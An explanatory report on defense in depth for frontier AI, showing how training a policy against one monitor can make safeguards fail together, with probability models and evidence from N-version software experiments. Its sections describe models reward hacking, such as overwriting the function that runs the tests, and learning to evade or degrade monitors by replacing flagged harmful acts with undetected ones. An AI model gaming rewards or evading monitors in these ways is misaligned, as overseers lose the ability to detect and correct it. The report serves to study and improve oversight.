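# How training one safeguard against another creates correlated failures in layered defenses

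## Layered safeguards and the assumption that they fail separately

Defense in depth means stacking several safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail on the same case. The idea comes from fields such as nuclear power, aviation and computer security, and developers now apply it to frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, applies the term to model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. Every safeguard misses some cases, so the stack does better than its best safeguard only to the extent that the safeguards miss different cases. Developers also use some safeguards to train others, or to train the model they all monitor, and this can change which cases each one misses.

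The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes the key to defense in depth as "creating multiple independent and redundant layers of defense". Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) adapted this definition for AI in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*. They illustrate the need for layers with a January 1961 accident in which a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. One bomb began its detonation process. Of its four safety mechanisms, the fall disengaged one and the breakup of the aircraft disabled two more, so a single low-voltage switch prevented the explosion. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event, like the breakup, disables several safeguards at once.

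### The layers around a frontier model

In safety training, developers train the model itself to decline harmful requests, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of its answers steer later ones. They may add adversarial training, which teaches the model to resist attempts to trick it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) rates both methods as effective but not reliable, and gives the limits of individual safeguards as the reason for layering them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) likewise judges current refusal training not robust enough on its own.

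Using several training methods does not necessarily create several layers of defense. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examined seven alignment techniques under seven conditions that might cause a technique to fail. Three techniques that fit easily into today's standard training pipeline shared almost all of their failure modes. The analysis was theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory, but it is a reason to count safety training as one layer, however many methods it includes.

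A monitor is a separate system, often another language model, that scores how suspicious a model's actions or reasoning look. Researchers call the monitored model the policy because they treat it as a rule for choosing actions. An action monitor reads the policy's outputs, such as answers, code, and commands to other software. A chain-of-thought (CoT) monitor reads the reasoning that many models write before they answer or act. An activation probe reads the policy's internal activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it produces each word.

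A probe is a small classifier that adds little computation because it reads activations the policy already computes. Kramár and colleagues estimate that having a second language model read everything could double the cost. Probes alone tend to be less accurate than language-model classifiers, according to *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), so developers often pair the two.

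People come last and read what the automated layers pass up to them. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and automated investigation before human response. Developers also filter training data, restrict access and test models before release. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026), a report from the governance research institute GovAI, covers these practices alongside monitoring.

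The protection that layers provide also depends on how they are connected. In a full stack, every layer examines every case and any one of them can stop it. A cascade uses less compute because some cases never reach the later layers. Kramár and colleagues put two thresholds on a probe's score. Requests below the lower one pass, requests above the upper one count as attacks, and only those in between go to a language model. Their cascade used the language model on less than 10% of requests and still missed fewer attacks than the language model alone. But an attack that scores below the lower threshold gets through even if the language model would have caught it, so independence between the two layers doesn't help against such attacks.

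### How a monitor's verdict enters training

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, attempts a task many times. A reward function scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small open model this way on programming problems. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 16 problems. An answer earned 3 points for passing the tests and half a point for code that compiled. A loophole in the environment let the model overwrite the function that ran the tests. Earning reward through such a flaw instead of doing the task is called reward hacking, and much of the research on training against monitors uses it as the misbehavior to catch.

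Developers can use a monitor in this training loop by subtracting a penalty from the reward of any attempt it flags, or by dropping flagged attempts so that the policy learns nothing from them. An undetected hack can still earn the same reward as an honest solution, and the algorithm then reinforces both. This report is mainly about the penalty, so "training against a monitor" here means putting the monitor's verdict into the policy's reward. A held-out monitor is one whose verdicts are not used in training.

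The effect of a monitor's errors depends on whether they are random or systematic. Wong and colleagues simulated a monitor with purely random errors by flipping 10% of the true labels. Against that monitor, hacking earned 0.8 points on average, less than the roughly 1.25 for an honest attempt. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed hacking as well as or better than a real probe and a real language-model judge, even though the real monitors were at least as accurate before training. A real monitor errs systematically, so training can move the policy toward its errors, whereas random errors contain no pattern for the policy to learn. If a second monitor errs in the same places, the policy may evade both, despite being trained against only the first.

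### The product rule and where it has to hold

Suppose layer *i* misses a share *mᵢ* of harmful cases. The joint miss rate is the share that every layer misses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) formulates the claim behind layering as the product *m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ*, which equals the joint miss rate if the layers fail independently. Three independent layers that each miss 10% would together miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If all three miss exactly the same cases, they together miss 10%, and two of them add nothing. The individual miss rates are the same in both situations, so a developer can't use them to tell which one applies.

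Dung and Mai give a more extreme example, in which a developer chooses between ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1 and a single technique that fails with probability 0.01. If the ten techniques fail independently, the probability that they all fail together is 0.0000000001. If their failures coincide perfectly, that probability is 0.1, and the developer would do better with the single technique.

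Real layers fall in between. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested the product rule on 560 proposed actions by AI agents, all of which should have been blocked. A layer of fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4% of them, and a language-model judge missed 10.5%. The product rule predicts that both would miss 1.4%, and they both missed 1.3%, or 7 cases. For two language-model judges that each missed 10.5%, the rule predicts 1.1%, but they both missed 5.2%, or 29 cases.

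The conditional miss rate, the share of one layer's misses that a second layer also misses, shows the difference more directly. For the two judges, it is about half. When the judge misses a case, the rules also miss it about 12% of the time, which is close to their miss rate on all 560 cases. The reason the judges overlap is less clear. Related models may share blind spots, a concern *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) raises about software pipelines in which generative models build, defend and attack the same code. But some cases are harder for every layer, an effect that formal models of coincident failure define precisely. Yang attributed between 31.8% and 61.8% of the judges' coupling to difficulty, depending on how he measured it.

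Yang counted misses on harmful actions separately from false alarms, because a harmful action gets through only if every layer misses it, while a harmless one raises an alarm if any layer flags it. Three layers with independent false alarm rates of 5% each would together flag about 14% of harmless actions. Overlap between the layers' false alarms would lower that rate, so a developer needs the layers' errors to be independent only on harmful actions.

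Statistics over all traffic can hide a complete lack of independence in how monitors fail on harmful requests. Suppose 1,000 of a million requests are harmful, and two monitors each raise false alarms on a random 5% of the harmless requests and both miss the same 100 harmful ones. The correlation between their errors over the whole million is about 0.002, which looks like independence, even though the second monitor catches none of the harmful requests that the first missed.

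The figures above count an escalation to a person as a catch, which is right only if a reviewer is there to act on it. When Yang counted escalations as misses instead, five of the study's conclusions reversed.

A finding that layers fail independently also holds only for the kind of cases tested. Yang's tests included no adversary that adapted to the layers, and on one set of actions from areas the rules did not target, the rule layer's miss rate reached 52.9%. Training a policy against a monitor also shifts the cases toward those the monitor gets wrong.

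### Evasion and degradation

Most monitors return a score, and cases that score above a chosen threshold are flagged. Wong and colleagues set the threshold so that 5% of harmless validation examples raised false alarms. The false alarm rate has to stay low because a monitor that blocks too many harmless conversations makes a service unusable. The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that score below the threshold.

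Two other measures need no threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. d′ ("d-prime") is the gap between the average scores of harmful and harmless cases, in standard deviations.

If both sets of scores follow normal curves of equal spread, one measure converts into the other. Take one harmful and one harmless score at random, in units of their common standard deviation. Their difference is also normal, with mean d′ and variance 2. The chance that it exceeds zero is therefore

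AUROC = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A d′ of 1 gives an AUROC of 0.76, and a d′ of 3 gives 0.98. Even the better of these monitors can miss a great deal. With d′ = 3, a threshold that allows 5% false alarms misses 9% of harmful cases, and one that allows 0.1% misses 54%.

These measures separate two kinds of damage. In evasion, harmful cases come to score as less suspicious, so a threshold set earlier no longer catches them. In degradation, the monitor becomes worse at telling harmful cases from harmless ones, whatever the threshold. The table uses invented scores that start as normal curves three standard deviations (SD) apart.

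| Change during training | d′ | AUROC | Misses, old threshold | False alarms, old threshold | Misses after resetting to 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.98 | 9% | 5% | 9% |
| Evasion: all scores fall by 1.5 SD | 3 | 0.98 | 56% | 0.1% | 9% |
| Degradation: harmless scores rise by 2 SD | 1 | 0.76 | 9% | 64% | 74% |
| Both: harmful scores fall by 2 SD | 1 | 0.76 | 74% | 5% | 74% |

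A developer with fresh labeled cases and a reason to look can repair pure evasion by resetting the threshold, but after degradation no threshold works well. A lab that tracked only AUROC would overlook the evasion in the second row, and a lab that tracked only misses at the old threshold would overlook the degradation in the third until people complained about false alarms. Papers use these terms differently. Wong and colleagues apply "evasion" to any learned change in the policy's responses that specifically lowers a monitor's accuracy, which can include both evasion and degradation as described here.

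### Four kinds of training that link safeguards

Training a policy against a monitor may remove the bad behavior or only the forms of it that the monitor flags, so experiments have to measure how much undetected misbehavior remains. They also have to check held-out monitors, because training on one signal can change the policy in ways that weaken a held-out one. This effect, called feedback spillover, can involve evasion, degradation or both. Finally, experiments have to measure how much the monitors' misses overlap, because two monitors could keep their individual miss rates through training but start missing the same cases instead of separate ones.

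To train a monitor against an attacker, people or a model built for the purpose produce harmful cases that the monitor misses, and the developer adds them to the monitor's training data. This leaves the policy unchanged, unlike the adversarial training in the safety report's list, which trains the model that receives the attacks. The monitor's miss rate should fall, but the stack improves only if the new catches include cases that the other layers miss. Yang's rule layer shows how a layer can improve without improving the stack, although no attacker was involved. An extra pack of rules for cloud services cut the layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, with escalations counted as misses. When combined with any three of the four judges, however, the improved layer caught no cases that the original layer and the same judges had missed.

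An attacker and a monitor can also train together, each learning from the latest version of the other. Because both keep changing, a rising detection rate against the current attacker is weak evidence that the monitor has become better at catching attacks in general. It may have learned only that attacker's patterns. To find out, researchers have to test the monitor on attacks from other sources, and check whether the attacks it misses also get past the remaining layers more often than before.

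A developer might also use one monitor to train another, for example by using a large language model's verdicts as labels for a probe that takes little compute. Every harmful case that the language model passes then enters the probe's training data marked as harmless, so the probe may learn to repeat the language model's errors as well as its correct judgments. Training the probe on the language model's known misses, correctly labeled by someone else, should instead lower the conditional miss rate. Comparing these two probes with a third trained on independent labels would show which one catches the most cases that the language model misses, and how much accuracy it loses on other cases.

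## Probability models of layers that fail together

Two layers can fail together simply because some harmful cases are harder to catch than others, even if the layers' builders never spoke to each other and no single event disables both. Software engineers worked out the mathematics in the 1980s while trying to make critical programs, such as those for flight control, more reliable. One idea was to have several teams write the same program separately and run all the versions side by side. Supporters hoped the versions would fail independently, as hardware components often do.

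### Why varying difficulty breaks the product rule

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) considers everyone who might write a given program and defines θ(*x*) as the share of them whose version would fail on input *x*. For safeguards, *x* is a harmful case and θ(*x*) is the probability that a layer built by a given method misses it. θ is near 0 for a crude attack and near 1 for an attack that almost no layer would notice.

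Suppose two teams use the same method to build one layer each, without contact. On any particular case the layers fail independently. Someone who already knows how hard the case is learns nothing about layer 2 from a miss by layer 1. Both layers therefore miss the case with probability θ(*x*)². The joint miss rate is the average of this square over all harmful cases, E[θ²]. The variance of θ measures how much the difficulty varies between cases:

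Var(θ) = E[(θ − E[θ])²] = E[θ²] − E[θ]².

Rearranging gives the Eckhardt–Lee result:

joint miss rate = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The product rule predicts a joint failure probability of E[θ]². The true probability is higher by the variance of θ, which is zero only if every case is equally hard. Otherwise, layers from the same method do worse on average than the product rule predicts, however strictly the teams are separated.

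Eckhardt and Lee illustrated this with two similar coins. Each lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely and both coins are tossed under the same one, each lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of the 0.25 expected if they were independent.

The gap can be much larger. Suppose 90% of harmful cases are of a common kind that a layer misses with probability 0.02, and 10% are of a rare kind that it misses with probability 0.82. The layer's overall miss rate is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82, or 10%. Two such layers both miss 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82², or 6.8%, of harmful cases, compared with 1% under the product rule. A third such layer lowers the joint miss rate only to 5.5%, and twelve are needed to bring it below 1%.

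*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains that a miss by layer 1 is evidence that the case was hard. In the example, the rare kind makes up 10% of harmful cases but 82% of layer 1's misses. Layer 2 misses 82% of those rare cases and 2% of the common ones, so it misses about 68% of the cases that layer 1 missed (0.82 × 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.02).

A low miss rate does not guarantee independence. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical population of programs in which 98.98% of inputs cause no version to fail, and no input causes more than a tenth of the versions to fail. The average version fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000. Two versions would both fail on about 6 inputs in a million, roughly 145 times the rate given by the product rule.

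The same reasoning applies to hardware. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, gives the example of an emergency cooling system with two similar pumps. If one fails to start, conditions are probably harsh, so the other is more likely to fail too. When each pump fails with probability *p*, the probability that both fail lies between *p*² and *p*. It reaches *p* if, under any given set of conditions, either all such pumps fail or none do. Engineers often represent this dependence with a single constant, the beta factor, whereas in the θ model it results from variation between cases.

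### Layers that find different cases hard

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the teams use different methods, so that each layer has its own difficulty function, θ₁ or θ₂. On a particular case both layers miss with probability θ₁(*x*)θ₂(*x*), and the average over all cases is

joint miss rate = E[θ₁θ₂] = E[θ₁]E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂).

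The covariance is positive if cases that are hard for one layer tend to be hard for the other. If they tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the pair does better than independent layers would. The Eckhardt–Lee result is the special case in which θ₁ and θ₂ are the same function, because the covariance of θ with itself is its variance.

The table pairs layer 1 from the worked example with three possible second layers, each of which misses 10% of harmful cases overall.

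| Layer 2 | Misses, common kind | Misses, rare kind | Joint miss rate | Conditional miss rate of layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same method as layer 1 | 2% | 82% | 6.8% | 68% |
| Equally good on both kinds | 10% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Better on the rare kind | 11% | 1% | 0.28% | 2.8% |

Choosing a second layer by its miss rate alone can therefore be a mistake. A layer that missed 60% of both kinds would be a poor safeguard by itself, but if it were paired with layer 1, the two would together miss 6% of harmful cases, slightly fewer than layer 1 and a second copy of its method would. However, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini point out that a second method can be very different from the first and still be so much worse that using it makes the pair less effective.

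Negative covariance does occur. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applies the formula to methods of finding faults in a program, a task closer to monitoring than writing rival versions. Computer science students searched two simulated railway signalling programs, each with eight planted faults. Twenty-seven students read the code and 36 ran tests. In one program, 81% of the readers but only 28% of the testers missed one fault, while 15% of the readers and 94% of the testers missed another. On average, readers missed 44% of that program's faults and testers 49%. Under the product rule, a reader and a tester together would miss 21.7%, but the fault-by-fault figures give 17.9%. In the other program the covariance was slightly positive, with 19.4% under the product rule and 19.9% from the fault-by-fault figures.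 The researchers calculated these joint rates from people who worked separately, and sixteen faults is a small sample. In their 2001 review, Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application.

The railway data also show that sorting cases into two kinds can understate how often layers fail together, because class averages hide the variation inside each class. When the researchers replaced the individual faults with two classes of fault, their estimate of what two code readers would both miss fell from 24.4% to 20.7%. The estimate for a reader paired with a tester barely changed. The 6.8% in the worked example likewise depends on the assumption that all rare cases are equally hard. If layers from this method always missed certain cases and never missed the others, two of them would both miss the full 10%.

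These formulas describe the average over all the layers that a method might produce, so a particular pair may do better or worse by luck. Eckhardt and Lee note that two versions can fail on separate inputs even if versions produced by the same method fail independently on average. For two finished layers with fixed verdicts, the same equation holds with each θ equal to 0 or 1, but a developer has to test that pair to find the covariance.

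### What training against layer 1 does to layer 2

Now suppose a developer trains the policy against layer 1 until it no longer does anything harmful that layer 1 flags, while the harmful acts that layer 1 misses continue as before. Neither layer changes. All the remaining harmful acts are layer 1's misses, so layer 2's miss rate on them is

E[θ₁θ₂] / E[θ₁] = E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂) / E[θ₁].

*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) gives this formula for the probability that one program fails on an input where another has failed. It describes layer 2's performance on a tenth of the harmful acts before training and on all of them after training.

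If both layers come from the same method, layer 2's miss rate rises from 10% to 68% because the cases it was good at are gone. Its weights and threshold have not changed. If layer 2 is equally good on both kinds of case, its miss rate stays at 10%, and if it is better on the rare kind, the rate falls to 2.8%. A developer who tested layer 2 only before training would have measured 10% in all three situations.

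The covariance is also zero if θ₁ is constant, regardless of which cases layer 2 tends to miss. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that err at random, so training against them would not raise layer 2's miss rate through selection.

In this model, the overlap between the layers exists before training, and training removes the easy cases that kept the average miss rate low. Afterwards, the usual statistics can show no problem. Layer 1 now misses 100% of harmful acts and layer 2 misses 68%, so the joint miss rate is 68%, as the product rule predicts. The correlation between their misses is undefined because layer 1's verdict never varies. To see what had happened, a lab would need each layer's miss rate from before and after training.

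### Removal and replacement

The calculation so far gives the share of harmful acts that layer 2 misses, but the amount of harm depends on what the policy does instead of the acts that layer 1 used to flag. In removal, it acts honestly instead, while in replacement it commits other harmful acts, which layer 1 misses. The table starts from 10,000 harmful acts and two layers built with the same method. It assumes that the replacement acts are as hard for layer 2 to catch as the acts that layer 1 missed before.

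| | Harmful acts | Flagged by layer 1 | Flagged by layer 2 | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 | 676 |
| After complete removal | 1,000 | 0 | 324 | 676 |
| After complete replacement | 10,000 | 0 | 3,240 | 6,760 |

Removal does not change the amount of undetected harm, but it reduces the number of harmful acts that at least one layer flags from 9,324 to 324. Someone who judged the policy by its flagged acts would conclude that it had become about 97% safer. The reduction is useful if flagged acts cause problems, for example because blocking them interrupts useful work, but the developer also loses most of the evidence that the policy misbehaves.

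Replacement multiplies undetected harm by 1/E[θ₁], which is ten here and is the same for any of the three second layers. If layer 1 missed only 1% of harmful acts, the factor would be a hundred, although the policy would then have fewer misses to discover. Layer 1 raises no alarms on harmful acts in either outcome, so the developer can't tell from the lack of alarms which one occurred.

Mixtures of the two are more likely than either extreme, and they can look like a success. Suppose honest acts replace 90% of the flagged acts, and harmful acts that layer 1 misses replace the other 10%. The number of harmful acts falls from 10,000 to 1,900, but the number that both layers miss rises from 676 to about 1,284.

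The policy's reward helps determine the mixture of hacks. Suppose an undetected reward hack earns 1 point, a flagged hack earns nothing, and an honest attempt earns 0.5 points on average. Against a layer that misses 10% of every kind of hack, any hack earns 0.1 points on average, so an honest attempt earns more. Against layer 1 from the worked example, a common hack earns 0.02 points on average but a rare one earns 0.82. Both layers have the same miss rate before training, but only the layer that misses every kind equally makes honesty the best choice throughout. Against layer 1, the policy still has to stumble on a rare hack before training can favor it, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that the policy tries.

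*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a 2025 post on the AI Alignment Forum, draws a related distinction for whole models. In its example, 10% of training ideas produce an aligned model, meaning one with the goals its developers intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. Out of 100 models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned would pass, so if the developer discards every model that fails, half of those left are aligned.

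Training against the test may give a different result. In the example, a misaligned model is assumed to need only a small change to pass. If training makes that change and no other, all 100 models pass and still only 10 are aligned. According to the post, this outcome is likely, but mathematics alone doesn't establish it. If training instead made every misaligned model that failed aligned, 91 of the 100 would be aligned. The test and the passing grade are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how training changes the misaligned models that fail.

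Throwing models away avoids replacement, but it still selects for misaligned models that the test misses. A second test with the same blind spots would tend to pass the 9 misaligned models that survive the first. One commenter on the post questioned its assumption that each training idea has an independent chance of working. If all the ideas succeed or fail together, trying another after a failed test does little good.

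### How far the assumptions hold

The 68% figure assumes that training removes every act that layer 1 flags. If training removes only half of them, layer 2 misses 15% of the remaining harmful acts. This miss rate rises to 37% if training removes 90% of the flagged acts, and to 62% if it removes 99%. Most of the rise comes late, when few flagged acts are left and the policy looks almost safe, so a check of layer 2 halfway through training could miss most of the problem.

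The calculation also holds θ fixed. This is partly true for a monitor that reads text, because an unchanged monitor judges the same text as it did before. But the acts within a kind may change, so rare cases may be harder after training than before. θ is less stable for a probe, because training alters the activations it reads. Wong and colleagues separated these effects by also scoring the trained policy's answers with the original model's activations. Early in training, the policy moved toward answers that the probe already misjudged, which is selection under a fixed θ. Later, the probe's scores for the same answers fell by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a change in θ, which a forecast from tests before training would leave out.

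For the same reason, a held-out layer may become less effective during training. The formula assumes that the policy learns nothing about layer 2, but *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, from the research group Aether, reports that training against one monitor sometimes weakened another. A developer can also accidentally let layer 2's verdicts influence which policy is chosen, for instance by keeping whichever of several training runs raises the fewest layer 2 alarms. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post about validation, argues that ordinary training objectives already contain many partial measures of alignment. If so, a layer can share information with the reward even if nobody trains on its verdicts. In the extreme case, the policy would also learn to avoid everything that layer 2 flags, and layer 2 would miss 100% of the remaining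 harmful acts.

Finally, the derivation requires the layers to miss independently on each particular case. Common training data can break this condition. Popov and Littlewood analyzed two programs whose developers debug them on randomly chosen sets of tests. If each program gets its own set, the condition survives. If both get the same set, they fail together on input *x* with probability

ζ(*x*)² + Var(ξ(*x*, *T*)).

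Here *T* is the set of tests, ξ(*x*, *T*) is the probability that a program debugged on *T* fails on *x*, and ζ(*x*) is the average of ξ over all the sets the developers might have chosen. The variance is large if a program's success on *x* depends heavily on which tests the developers chose. Similarly, two monitors that learn from the same collection of attacks may both miss an attack that isn't in it.

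Separate data is not always better. Popov and Littlewood note that when tests take a lot of effort to write but little to run, developers may get the best results by running every test on both programs. The programs become more alike, but testing removes more faults from each, so the pair can end up more reliable.

Looking for disagreements between layers is riskier. Popov and Littlewood consider developers who compare two programs' outputs and fix whichever program is wrong when they differ. If both programs fail in the same way, the developers see no difference, and in the worst case the procedure improves each program without improving the pair. Similarly, two monitors that both pass a harmful act agree, so this method never reveals their shared misses. In the worked example, suppose the developer corrects every disagreement but the shared misses remain. Each layer's miss rate falls from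 10% to 6.8%, but the joint miss rate stays at 6.8%, so the conditional miss rate rises from 68% to 100%.

### The argument from training to correlated failure

The case for expecting harm from training against a monitor has five premises and two conclusions:

1. Some harmful acts are harder for layer 1 to catch than others.
2. The acts that are hard for layer 1 tend to be hard for layer 2.
3. Training against layer 1 reduces the acts it flags by a larger proportion than the harmful acts it misses.
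4. Training does not make layer 2 better at catching the acts that remain.
5. *Conclusion:* layer 2 misses a larger share of harmful acts after training than before.
6. Harmful acts that layer 1 misses take the place of some of the acts it used to flag.
7. *Conclusion:* if enough acts change in this way, more harm gets past both layers than before training.

Premise 1 is hard to doubt. Eckhardt and Lee thought difficulty was unlikely to be constant in most applications, and for a real monitor it would be constant only if the monitor's errors were as random as a simulated one's.

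A lab can check premise 2 without training anything, by running both layers on the same labeled harmful acts. The result depends on which layers are paired. In Yang's tests, two language-model judges overlapped heavily, while a judge and the fixed rules did not. However, training may lead the policy to kinds of acts that the test set doesn't include.

Only training experiments can settle premises 3, 4 and 6. Premise 3 is plausible because a penalty acts directly on what layer 1 flags, but a policy might learn to behave honestly in general and also give up the undetected acts. Layer 2 could also become better at catching what remains, contrary to premise 4. The Aether experiments found changes in both directions but did not measure how often one monitor catches what another misses.

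Premise 6 has the largest effect on the amount of harm, and even a small amount of replacement can outweigh the benefit of honest learning. Suppose training eliminates half of the 1,000 harmful acts that layer 1 misses in the example of 10,000. Undetected harm returns to its original level if 500 of the 9,000 flagged acts, fewer than 6%, are replaced by new acts that layer 1 misses and that are as hard for layer 2 to catch as the original misses. If more are replaced, undetected harm is higher than before training, even though the policy commits about 90% fewer harmful acts.

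## Evidence from software and safety engineering

Under the Eckhardt–Lee model, separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs, but measuring how often real programs do so requires an experiment. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran such an experiment in the 1980s to test N-version programming, in which N teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority output. Airbus was already using two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310. High costs limited the method mostly to safety-critical systems. Now that language models write programs cheaply, people have started experimenting with it again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

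### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), 27 students at two universities worked from the same specification, each writing a program to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set might have removed the same faults from every program and hidden the dependence that Knight and Leveson wanted to measure.

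They then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and checked the results against a 28th program that had already passed several million tests. Six programs never failed, and the average program failed on 0.07% of inputs. If programs fail independently with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*₂₇, the chance that two or more fail on the same input is

1 − P₀ − P₁,

where P₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*₂₇) is the chance that none fails and P₁ is the chance that exactly one does. With the measured failure rates, this comes to about 126 inputs in a million. The actual number was 1,255, about ten times as many and 100 standard deviations above the prediction. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

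Some pairs of programs were much further from independence. One program failed on 97 inputs, and a program from the other university failed on 94 of those but on only 0.23% of all inputs. Developing the programs at two universities gave little protection, since all the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analyzed occurred in programs from both.

One such fault was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at the middle point is 180 degrees or the angle at an end point is zero, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. But programs with the same fault need not fail together. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases. Each of their programs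 failed between 71 and 206 times as a result, but only eight inputs made more than one of them fail this way.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, as in the Eckhardt–Lee model. They also suggested that compilers and tests may catch one programmer's random slips more easily than shared misconceptions. In that case, ordinary checking would leave a higher proportion of shared faults, even if it added none.

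### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the finding. They argued that the experiment's programming process was casual, that the testing was inadequate and that the program was too small to allow much diversity. They also said their own experiments had given different results.

About five years after first presenting the experiment, Knight and Leveson answered their critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They pointed out that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The specification for the latest UCLA study was longer, but it prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which left programmers less room to differ.

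The UCLA team had also counted identical faults instead of coincident failures, so it had not tested independence. Of the 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted, two formed an identical pair. Later tests found five more faults, two of which formed an identical pair. The share of faults in identical pairs was therefore 2% before acceptance and 40% among the faults that survived the earlier testing. Knight and Leveson's second explanation predicts a rise, but five faults are too few to settle anything.

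A NASA-led group that included John Kelly, one of the critics, later ran 20 other programs on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently. The critics' best evidence on how much testing can help comes from *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability*, which found 61 faults in 20 programs, fewer than 12% of them positively correlated. Most of the shared faults were trivial, and proper testing easily detected them. The two difficult ones came from ambiguities in the specification. But Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures.

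The case against assuming independence is therefore strong, but the amount of dependence varies with the problem and the testing. Redundancy still helped in Knight and Leveson's data. A majority vote among three programs failed on 0.004% of inputs on average, about 17 times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the vote would have failed roughly 600 times less often than a single program.

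Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* concludes that no experiment can justify the assumption that failures are independent at very high levels of reliability. US aviation practice, for example, allows critical systems at most one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

### Shared tests and separate tests

Knight and Leveson studied finished programs, but the closest precedent for training safeguards on each other is research on pairs of programs that are still being debugged. As the previous section described, Popov and Littlewood found that debugging two programs on the same random tests adds a variance term to their joint failure probability.

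Suppose two programs contain the same fault, and a random set of tests has a 50% chance of revealing it. If each program gets its own set, the fault survives in both with probability 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If they share a set, the developers either remove the fault from both programs or leave it in both, so it survives in both with probability 0.5. The difference of 0.25 is the variance term at its largest possible value.

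If the developers instead run both sets of tests on both programs, the fault again survives in both with probability 0.25, but the probability that it survives in any one program falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Running every test on both programs can therefore be the best choice, even though it makes them more alike.

Popov and Littlewood point out that other shared influences can have the same effect. If one team finds an ambiguity in the specification and every team receives the same clarification, this is like running a shared test on part of the program. If the clarification is wrong, all the programs can fail in that part. Two teams building AI monitors would face the same risk if they relied on the same flawed definition of harmful behavior.

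Bishop (2015), in *Modeling the Impact of Testing on Diverse Programs*, counted faults instead of failing inputs. In his model, programmers draw from a pool of possible mistakes, and fault *i* enters each program with probability *s*(*i*). The expected proportion of one program's faults that the other also contains is

β = Σ*s*(*i*)² / Σ*s*(*i*).

The table applies his results to two programs that each start with 50 faults, five of them shared, so β is 10%. Testing then removes 90% of the faults from each program.

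| How testing removes faults | Faults left in each program | Shared faults left, on average | Proportion shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the same order in both programs | 5 | 0.5 | 10% |
| At random in at least one program | 5 | 0.05 | 1% |

The first row assumes that the order in which tests find mistakes is unrelated to how common each mistake is. If tests find rare mistakes first, the proportion shared moves toward the probability of the most common mistake, which can be far above 10%. Bishop found little sign of a link between order and frequency in Knight and Leveson's data, but he called for more studies. In his model, as in Popov and Littlewood's, separate testing leaves fewer shared faults. His model also indicates that shared testing need not raise the proportion shared above its starting level.

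### Comparing programs with each other

Both kinds of testing require someone to know the right output, but the comparison method from the previous section, which engineers call back-to-back testing, does not. Each input has four possible outcomes.

| Outputs | Comparison | What developers do |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | Same | Nothing |
| One correct, one wrong | Different | Fix the wrong program |
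| Both wrong in different ways | Different | Fix both |
| Both wrong in the same way | Same | Nothing |

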